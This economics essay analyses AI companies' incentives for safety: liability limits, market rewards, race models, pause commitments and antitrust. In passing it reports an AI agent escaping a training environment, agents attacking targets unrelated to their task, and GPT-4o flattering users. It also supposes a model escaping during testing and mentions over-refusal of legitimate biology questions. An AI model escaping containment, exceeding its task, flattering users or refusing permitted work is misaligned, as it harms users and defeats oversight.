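Economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay in full for the harm it might cause. Potential damages beyond the value of its assets give it no further reason to be careful. *The judgment proof problem* (1986), by Steven Shavell, is the classic analysis. Limited liability makes the problem worse by protecting shareholders' personal assets. A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy full insurance, since part of the premium would cover damages it would never have paid.

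Shavell (2005) explains that judgment-proof parties take too little care and also engage in risky activities too often. Suppose the model in the example would earn $400 million before safety spending and accidents. The company would spend $161 million on safety and have expected losses of $100 million, for a total of $261 million, so it would build the model. Even with the best precautions, the total cost, including other people's losses, would be $561 million. Unless other people gained at least $161 million from the model, it would be better not to build it.

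The possibility of bankruptcy also has a small effect in the other direction. It makes precautions slightly cheaper for a company's owners, because victims can't collect money that the company has already spent. If the chance of an accident is 0.2%, though, this discount is only about a fifth of a cent per dollar.

There is good evidence of judgment-proofness in the oil industry. A 2001 Texas law required drillers to buy private insurance for damages beyond their own assets, according to an American Economic Association research summary. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms then caused much less environmental damage and produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. If the small firms had already been paying for the damage they caused, the requirement should have changed their behaviour much less.

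Leading AI developers are far richer than small drillers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether they could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft easily could, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, because they might have had to persuade investors to put in more money after a disaster.

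His figures date from mid-2025, when he valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. The company has since raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*. Anthropic could probably survive a $20 billion judgment now.

Trout thinks the large developers' inability to pay for all the harm they might cause matters less than other pressures, including the race for market share, the cost of research that rivals can copy and the overconfidence common among founders. He had previously argued that this inability, known as judgment-proofness, was the main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

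This argument is persuasive for a $20 billion accident, but less so for the much larger ones that worry many AI researchers. No developer could pay $1 trillion in damages. Anthropic is valued at $965 billion, but victims could not count on collecting that much, because after a catastrophe the staff might leave and the share price would probably collapse.

Anthropic makes a similar point in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. It warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns that a catastrophic incident could cause losses larger than insurers could cover, and that more safety testing could affect its competitive position (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). These warnings are weak evidence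 of how Anthropic's managers weigh safety against profit, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits, and this list runs to almost 70,000 words (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

If a company goes bankrupt, its owners also lose its future profits, which can make them more careful than its current assets would suggest. But this depends on what they think is most likely to bankrupt it. Trout argues that for many AI startups, falling behind competitors is a more pressing danger than a rare and uncertain lawsuit. Such a startup might cut safety spending to survive.

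### Customers and bystanders

A product accident harms the company's customers, while a non-product accident harms people who never dealt with the company. Trout combines this distinction with the size of the accident and gives AI examples much like these.

| | Harm to customers | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A user follows a chatbot's bad advice | A model reproduces an author's copyrighted work |
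| **Large and rare** | A coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a customer's platform | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes |

Customers can punish a dangerous product by paying less for it. Suppose two companies sell similar AI assistants, but one makes mistakes that cost the average user $10 a year. If users know this, they will pay up to $10 a year less for it. The company then has a reason to spend up to $10 per user each year on fixing the mistakes, even if nobody sues. The victim of a cyberattack carried out with the assistant can't do the same, because she isn't a customer. Unless the law makes the company pay for her loss, it may cost the company very little.

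Studies of share prices support this distinction. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examines fines that British regulators imposed on financial firms for misconduct. When the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, the damage to their reputations cut the firms' market value by nearly nine times the fine, on top of the fine itself. The regulators made only one public announcement per case, which made the effect easier to measure. A 2011 version of the study reported that share prices, if anything, rose slightly when the misconduct had harmed third parties.

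Pollution follows a similar pattern. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that American companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties. Investors seemed to expect the companies to pay their fines and keep their customers. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed the result and found no significant reputational penalty on average in newer data either. None of these studies covers AI companies, and a much larger disaster might frighten customers who were not hurt by it.

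Even with product accidents, the market works well only if customers can judge how safe a product is. Trout's review of the economics literature finds that companies take less care when customers know less. Reputation and liability can partly make up for this, but small companies may escape both. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes startups that sell AI legal advice as typical judgment-proof companies, because bad advice could cost clients far more than the startups own. Many of these companies also limit their liability in their terms of service. Clients may discover a mistake only years later in court, long after they have paid for the advice.

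How often a failure happens also affects whether preventing it pays. Chatbots often present invented claims as fact, an error known as hallucination. Customers notice, and banks and other cautious businesses hold back from using AI for important work. A company that solved the problem would win a great deal of business, so developers have a strong reason to work on it. Customers have no such experience of very rare catastrophes. In Trout's view, a company that makes one less likely can't count on winning customers by doing so, even if some of those customers would be among the victims.

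### A model of the AI supply chain

Many businesses rent an AI model instead of building one, so the company that trains the model and the company that deploys it may have different reasons to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model of one provider and several competing firms. In the paper's example, travel agencies use a chatbot for customer service, and an agency's reputation suffers if the chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking.

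The provider and the firms make their decisions in four stages.

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to pay for.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to sell.

Each party looks ahead to the later stages. When a firm chooses its own safety training, it balances the cost of more training against the profit it would otherwise lose to accidents. The amount it aims for is

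k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The symbols have the following meanings.

- **k_m** is the total safety training the firm wants its model to have, measured in training examples. It includes what the provider's training contributes.
- **b** is the accident penalty, meaning the part of the firm's accident costs per sale that safety training can reduce. It includes fines and damage to reputation.
- **A** is how much profit the firm loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit. It is larger in a bigger market.
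- **λ** is the cost of one more training example.
- **β** describes how quickly accidents become rarer as training increases.

Accidents cost the firm Ab/k^β in lost profit, and k training examples cost λk. One more example reduces the accident cost by about βbA/k^(β+1), so the firm keeps adding examples until that saving falls to λ. Solving for k gives the formula.

If β is 1, doubling the training halves the number of accidents, and the formula becomes the square root of bA/λ. Quadrupling the accident penalty then doubles the safety training the firm wants, say from 10,000 examples to 20,000. If the provider's training already counts for 4,000, the firm's own share more than doubles, from 6,000 to 16,000. But the accident rate only halves, so regulators would have to raise penalties steeply to make accidents rare.

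### Why the firms spend more and the provider less

The firms can invest more in safety than would be best for their industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take some sales from its competitors. The firm counts those sales as a gain, but its competitors' losses offset them in the industry's total. With five firms, moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, his formulas imply that each firm aims for about 53% more safety training than would maximize the industry's total profit.

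In the same example, though, the firms aim for about 3% less than the level that is best for companies and consumers together, as Tsoy measures it. For them to overshoot that level too, there must be enough firms or their products must be similar enough.

Bargaining weakens the provider's incentive to make its AI safer. In the basic version of the model, the provider pays nothing when accidents happen, and it profits from safety only because firms will pay higher fees for safer AI. But it has to pay for the training before it negotiates those fees, and it then receives only part of the benefit. Suppose that $30 million of training by the provider would save each of five firms $10 million on their own training, or $50 million in total. If the provider can capture only half of the savings through its fees, it gets $25 million and loses $5 million, so it doesn't do the training. The firms would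 be better off paying for it together, but each negotiates alone.

This doesn't always make the finished products less safe. In the example, each firm does the training itself, and the industry spends $50 million instead of $30 million for the same level of safety. The products become less safe when the firms depend on the provider for nearly all of their safety. Many businesses that use the leading models today are probably closer to this second case, since they rent access and have little ability to retrain the models.

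Tsoy finds that moving part of the existing liability for accidents from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. Adding new liability usually raises investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost may mainly shrink the market and leave everyone with less reason to invest.

### What the model leaves out

Tsoy considers lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, that become steadily rarer with more training data. He excludes catastrophic risks. His formula shouldn't be applied to a trillion-dollar accident, because raising the penalty beyond what the company can pay has no further effect. Catastrophic failures may also be too rare, or too different from one another, for more training data to reduce them predictably.

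His main measure of welfare, which adds companies' profits to what consumers gain from buying the products, also leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. When a chatbot's bad advice costs a traveller $500, the loss counts only to the extent that the agency pays for it through fines or a damaged reputation. An appendix adds consumer harm and finds that this can lower the best level of safety investment as well as raise it. Safer models have lower costs, so companies sell more, and more use can mean more of the accidents that training cannot prevent. The appendix doesn't separately count harm to people outside the market.

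The model also assumes that AI lowers costs only slightly, so no firm can use it to drive competitors out of business. That assumption is reasonable for a travel agency's chatbot but not for a transformative technology. The model's most useful lesson is probably about bargaining. A provider that gets only part of the benefit of its safety work has less reason to do it, whether or not AI transforms the economy.

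### Which safety measures pay?

Safety measures that protect customers are the most likely to pay for themselves. They include reducing hallucinations, keeping a customer's data private, and stopping attackers from hijacking an AI agent with instructions hidden in a web page. A business buying an AI system wants all of these and may pay more for them, although it may struggle to check whether they work.

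Companies also have a reason to protect their models from hackers, because the models are expensive to build. This security also keeps the models away from criminals who might remove their safeguards. But a developer will compare the cost of security with the model's value to its own business, and a thief who used the model to attack a power grid could do damage far greater than that value.

A company gains much less from preventing mass harm. A model that refuses to help someone make a biological weapon protects everybody, including people who have never used AI. Few customers would pay extra for that refusal, and some honest biologists may be annoyed when the model also refuses legitimate questions. Tests for dangerous capabilities also bring the company little return, and they can delay a release. Trout points to reports that leading companies have rushed these tests or completed them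 only after releasing a model. He also notes that OpenAI disbanded its team working on controlling AI systems more capable than people. These examples fit his theory, but we can't infer from them how much the companies would have spent if the incentives had been better.

Safety research can also benefit a company's competitors, who can copy a published technique without paying for the failed experiments behind it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when a company checks its AI's work, it also creates tools, precedents and knowledge that help the whole economy, but it bears the full cost and keeps only a small share of the benefit. Companies therefore do too little checking, especially where liability is weak or the harm is spread thinly over many people.

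Some measures help both customers and the public. Developers have put great effort into training models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models more useful and less likely to produce harmful material. Programmers want an assistant that follows instructions, and Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, suggest that competition to build better coding assistants could make AI easier to control, even if no company was trying to make it safer.

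This could be a large benefit, but it has limits. An assistant that follows instructions will also follow a criminal's, unless the developer trains it to refuse. A customer who is happy with an assistant's everyday work also has little reason to pay to find out how it would behave in a rare situation where it could do enormous damage.

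## Does competition between AI companies raise or lower safety?

Competition can encourage safety when customers would suffer the harm and can switch to another company. In Tsoy's model, for example, safer firms win sales from their competitors. The stakes in such a market are also limited, because a company that falls behind loses some customers and can win them back next year with a better product.

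The race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, may differ in both respects. An AGI that nobody could control would harm everyone, so customers couldn't protect themselves by buying from a more careful company. The first company to build AGI might also gain a lead that no rival could close. In economic models of that kind of race, competition tends to make AI more dangerous.

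### A race for one prize

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, but leaves less for reducing the risk that its AGI causes a catastrophe. The first company to reach AGI gets the prize, while a catastrophe caused by any company harms them all.

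They find that spreading the same total resources over more companies makes the industry faster and its AGI more dangerous. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost every company $300 billion. Each company's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed. Going 1% faster also raises the chance that its own AGI causes a catastrophe, d, by 0.5% of its current level, for example from 20% to 20.1%. With n equal companies, each chooses the speed at which

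(1 − 1/n) × 100 × (1 − d) = 0.5 × (100 + 300) × d

The left side measures what a company gains by going slightly faster, and the right side measures what it loses, both in proportion to its chance of winning. The gain is larger with more rivals. A company with one equal rival accounts for half of the industry's speed, so going 1% faster raises its chance of winning by about 0.5%, from 50% to 50.25%. With nine equal rivals, its chance rises by about 0.9%, from 10% to 10.09%. Solving for d gives these results.

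| Companies | Chance of catastrophe | Expected result for the winner | Expected result for each loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +$20 billion | −$60 billion |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −$75 billion |
| 5 | 29% | −$14 billion | −$86 billion |
| 10 | 31% | −$24 billion | −$93 billion |

With more than three companies, even the winner would be better off if nobody built AGI, but they race anyway because losing is worse. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find a critical number of companies beyond which this happens. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

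A shared catastrophe therefore deters companies less than its size suggests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the decision of when to deploy AGI and finds that even an enormous catastrophe has no deterrent effect, because the risk affects all the players alike and cancels out of their decisions. That seems too strong if a company can make its own AI safer. In the example above, raising the cost of a catastrophe from $300 billion to $3 trillion would cut the risk with five companies from 29% to about 5%. But for that to happen, the people in charge would have to care about losses far greater than the company's value, such as the loss of their own lives.

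### Would fewer companies be safer?

Theoretical evidence is stronger on the effect of going from one company to two than from five to ten. In an earlier model by one of the same economists, Polborn (2025), the danger arises once there are two competitors, but adding more makes the contest less reckless. The most reckless player in that model alone determines which levels of risk the others can settle on. The effect of a sixth company therefore depends on details of the model that nobody can yet check against a real AGI race.

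Restricting resources such as computing power doesn't reliably help either. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per company always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number of companies, though, they can also make it safer, because each company can do more safety work as well as move faster. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly finds that a large enough subsidy to one company can give it enough of an advantage to both win and be very safe.

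Both proposals would make a private company more powerful, or tie it more closely to the government paying the subsidy. By contrast, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A cautious public AGI project would avoid giving a private owner the lead, and Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors think it could also encourage private companies to slow down. But the officials running it would have to resist the temptation to race.

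### When can a promise slow a rival?

We can use the same prize and losses to show what a promise achieves. Suppose two companies, A and B, can each be careful or fast. A careful company's AGI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a fast company's has a 30% chance. A fast company beats a careful one nine times out of ten. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives the expected results in billions of dollars, with A's result listed first.

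| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 43, 43 | −72, −19 |
| **A is fast** | −19, −72 | −55, −55 |

If both are fast, for instance, the winner expects to lose $20 billion and the loser $90 billion, an average of $55 billion.

If A expects B to be fast, A will be fast too, because losing $55 billion is better than losing $72 billion. But if A expects B to be careful, A does best by being careful as well. The companies could therefore end up both fast or both careful, depending on what each expects of the other. If A can prove in advance that it will be careful, B's best response is to slow down, and both gain. Bueno de Mesquita et al. likewise find that one company's credible commitment to go slowly should lead its competitors to slow down.

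A's promise only works if the companies think that going fast is very dangerous. If they put the chance of catastrophe from a fast company's AGI at 10% instead of 30%, B expects $53 billion from going fast against a careful A, compared with $43 billion from being careful too, so A's promise helps B win. The 10% case is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that description of the real race and lets readers enter their own estimates of the danger. This is sensible because people who accept the same economics can still disagree about whether a promise would work.

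A company also has to make its promise believable. If B suspects that A is secretly going fast, the promise changes nothing. So it matters whether outsiders can check what a company is doing.

### Releasing too early, or too late

Companies also compete over when to release a model they have already built. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two companies that can either release immediately or run a beta test first. A company that releases first gains a larger share of the market. If its AI turns out to be unsafe, it can withdraw the product, but the harm has already happened and the company pays for only part of it.

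The advantage of going first can tempt two competing AI companies to release before testing, even when their combined profits would be higher if both waited. The temptation is stronger if their technologies are alike, because one company's AI is then more likely to be safe when the other's is, and that is when a late release loses the most market share. But competition can also delay a release. If the technologies are very similar and beta tests reveal little, each company would prefer that the other go first and discover the problems.

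For a given advantage from going first, whether the two companies race or wait depends on how risky the technology is. They race when it is relatively safe, wait too much when it is riskier, and both stay out of the market in the first period when it is very risky, as they should. This last result is reassuring only if the companies know how risky their technology is and would pay for enough of the harm.

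Choi and his co-authors conclude that a company with no competitors releases its product at the right time if it pays for the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit. Suppose an accident would cause $400 million of harm, of which the company would pay $100 million. If the product brings the company $20 million in profit and its customers $60 million in benefits beyond what they paid, the company pays for a quarter of the harm and receives a quarter of the benefit. It then weighs the two as society would. When two companies compete, matching these shares isn't enough, because each still has a reason to release first.

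Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly society should adopt a technology when nobody knows whether it is dangerous. If it does prove dangerous, some of the industries using it may be unable to switch back. A simplified version for one industry captures the main trade-off. Society should adopt the technology once

G ≥ μ × λ × η × D

The symbols have the following meanings.

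- **G** is the yearly gain from using the new technology instead of the old one.
- **μ** is the current probability that the technology is dangerous.
- **λ** is the yearly chance that a dangerous technology reveals its danger.
- **η** is the chance that the industry can't switch back when that happens.
- **D** is the total harm if it can't.

Each year without bad news makes it more likely that the technology is safe. If the probability of danger starts at μ₀, after t years it has fallen to

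μ = μ₀e^(−λt) / (1 − μ₀ + μ₀e^(−λt))

Suppose the gain is $10 billion a year, the initial probability of danger is 50%, λ is 10%, η is 50% and the harm is $1 trillion. The expected harm is $25 billion a year, so society should wait until the probability of danger has dropped to 20%, which takes about 14 years. A company that bears a fifth of the harm but receives the whole gain expects to lose only $5 billion a year from the harm, so it adopts the technology immediately.

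Acemoglu and Lensman's full model covers many industries and a technology that keeps improving, and they find that it is best to adopt the technology gradually, usually speeding up over time. They also find that if the harm is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because an industry that can't switch back is stuck with a more harmful technology. A single rule for all industries helps but usually isn't enough, since the danger differs between them.

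Joshua Gans replied in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025) that the case for waiting depends on how people learn about the danger. In the example, the probability of danger falls even if the industry never uses the technology. If only real use can reveal the danger, the probability will still be 50% after 14 years of waiting. Early adoption is then useful because it reveals problems, especially if people can reverse the adoption. Lowering η from 50% to 10% would reduce the expected harm to $5 billion a year, and society should then adopt the technology at once, even without counting the value of what it would learn.

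Gans's reply is convincing for a chatbot that gives bad travel advice, since its owner can switch it off, but much less so for a system that could copy itself onto other people's computers, because the first serious failure might be irreversible. Learning from a model also doesn't always require selling it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little because the models of the time were too weak to study the relevant dangers, whereas current ones provide plenty of useful evidence. This supports having capable models to examine, but researchers can do much of that work before a public release.

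### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also spread good practices. In a "race to the top", as he describes it, a careful company publishes safety techniques that others can copy and attracts employees who care about safety, so its competitors have to match it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

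This could work even if no customer pays extra for protection against a catastrophe, since skilled researchers are scarce and many of them care about the danger. But Amodei admits the strategy has a tension. A company has more influence over its competitors when it is in the lead, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The company reduces the overall danger only if the good practices it spreads outweigh the risk from the extra speed.

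Published safety policies are the best evidence that companies copy each other. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own versions within eight months. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated such frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Competition for staff and reputation doesn't fully explain this, because governments had also pressed companies to write these documents. Copying a policy is also easier than delaying a product.

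Anthropic's original policy included a much more demanding promise, to pause training if a model became too dangerous for the company's safeguards. In February 2026, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

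The race model predicts this when a company doubts that its rivals will slow down too. It is also evidence against the strongest version of the race to the top, since the best-known careful company gave up its most demanding promise instead of getting the others to match it. The promise was a limited constraint in any case, because Anthropic itself decided whether a model was too dangerous and could rewrite the policy when keeping it became expensive.

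Companies have still accepted some competitive disadvantage voluntarily. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its restricted training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The company said this came "at a real competitive cost". A temporary pause after a frightening failure in a company's own system is easier to explain to investors than a pause to prevent a danger nobody has seen yet.

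### Shared limits

The same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei worried that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. His plan had three steps.

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
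2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step regardless of what others did, and has since begun working with evaluators. If the evaluators have enough access and can publish what they find, they could give others reason to believe a promise to go slowly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the plan. But Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down.

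On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment. But as Constantin reports, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

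They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and lower scores are better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores the week before. He acknowledged that publishing them would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

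Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing its own figures for pretraining loss, another way of expressing the same measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that he was "responding in kind" and was eager to work on shared measures. This exchange is a small example of a race to the top. Anthropic had already published other figures in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including how much of its AI research was led by AI.

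Kaplan nevertheless thinks that loss has serious weaknesses as a basis for limits. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable and push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company could stay just within the limit and still build a much more dangerous model.

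A company gives up far less by sharing a graph than by stopping a profitable project. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. The proposals of late 2026 leave most of this open.

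### Is it legal to agree to slow down?

American competition law could prevent companies from making such an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without considering any benefits. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A second Lawfare article calls a coordinated pause a hard case. Its purpose may be safety, but it is also an agreement between direct competitors to hold back products that customers want.

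A safety motive might not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. A professional society of engineers defended its ban on price competition by arguing that such competition would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. Companies could also use cooperation to delay safety measures. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting guilt.

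In September 2026, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of coordinating to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, since a company may legally slow down on its own. Pachocki's proposal that developers adopt common limits individually might therefore reduce the legal risk. But a court can infer an agreement from companies' behaviour, so publicly inviting others to adopt the same limit still carries some risk.

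The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

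The race model offers a less suspicious explanation. A company that would like to be more careful but fears losing has a reason to want both regulation and a legal agreement, because either would stop its rivals from going faster. Bueno de Mesquita made this point about companies' calls for regulation. But a company that wanted only to protect its lead might ask for the same things, so the request is weak evidence of its motives. The terms it will accept are better evidence, because a company mainly interested in safety should be willing to accept outside inspectors, a time limit and a ban on discussing prices or customers.

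AI companies may not need a broad antitrust exemption to work together on safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, sharing the results of a safety test is much easier to defend than agreeing on a release date. The government could still make the rules clearer. At the end of its term, the Biden administration withdrew the long-standing guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and the antitrust agencies did not ask for comments on possible new guidance until February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

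Congress could also impose the limits itself. Companies would not be conspiring with each other by obeying a federal limit, and competition law already lets them lobby for one together. A law would bind American developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement, which matters because one fast company can make all the others speed up.

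## Have buyers and investors rewarded safety so far?

If customers paid enough for safe AI, careful companies would win business from careless ones, and there would be less need for agreements or federal limits. Some evidence on this now comes from AI sales, a very large share offering and two older industries. Nearly all of it concerns ordinary failures, because there has not yet been an AI catastrophe to show how customers or investors would react.

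### Training on human feedback

The clearest case of a safety technique that made money is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a company trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI researchers led by Long Ouyang published the best-known early comparison in 2022. They started with GPT-3, which was good at predicting text but often failed to do what users asked, and trained it on answers that contractors wrote. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each request, and the team trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, the team adjusted the first model to produce answers that the second would score highly, and called the result InstructGPT.

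Contractors preferred the answers of OpenAI's InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size to the full GPT-3. On tasks that called for using only the information provided, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT took under 2% of the computing power needed to train GPT-3. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying customers in January 2022 and used similar methods to train ChatGPT, which it released that November.

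This technique was cheap and customers liked the result, so it almost certainly paid for itself. But InstructGPT was also better at following harmful instructions. When the researchers explicitly asked it for toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's.

### When users prefer the worse model

Human feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised terrible ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. The company began withdrawing the update after three days. It later explained that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and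 later called this the wrong decision.

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied the same preference in two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who received flattering replies became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies more highly and were more willing to use the model again. Part of the harm fell on the other person in the conflict, who had no say in which model the user chose.

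Public embarrassment made OpenAI act quickly in April. In August, though, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. Enough users complained that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. Many of them missed its warmth and personality, so we can't tell from their complaints how much of the demand was for flattery.

### What do businesses pay for?

Business customers might be more careful, since a bad answer can cost them money. In a 2024 survey of 600 American IT decision-makers by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, 46% gave security and safety as a reason for moving to a new language model. Slightly fewer mentioned price (44%) or performance (42%). This is some evidence that businesses reward safety, but it is not strong. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, the survey combined safety with security, and respondents can say they care about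 safety without acting on it. In 2025, Menlo concluded that companies switched models mainly to get better performance.

Experiments that make people choose between products with different prices are more informative. In one such experiment in 2022, Pascal König, Stefan Wurster and Markus Siewert asked more than 1,000 people in Germany to choose between imaginary AI assistants. Participants were willing to pay more for an assistant that explained its decisions, but not for one that was better for the environment. An explanation helps the person who pays for it, while most of the benefit of lower energy use goes to other people. The participants were consumers, and companies may buy differently.

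Anthropic's commercial success is weak evidence that buyers will pay for safety, because customers may have chosen Claude for its coding ability. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes safety as central to the company's brand. But PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) identifies the company's main advantage over competitors as Claude Code, a programming tool with $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue and 54% of the enterprise coding market. Customers have built the tool so deeply into their software and compliance systems that switching would be expensive.

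Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that businesses hold back from using AI because they can't judge the risk. They describe the value of an AI investment to a buyer with a standard formula:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

The symbols have the following meanings.

- **RAV** is the risk-adjusted value of the investment.
- **E(X)** is the average profit the buyer expects.
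- **σ(X)** is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results could vary.
- **λ** is how strongly the buyer dislikes uncertainty.

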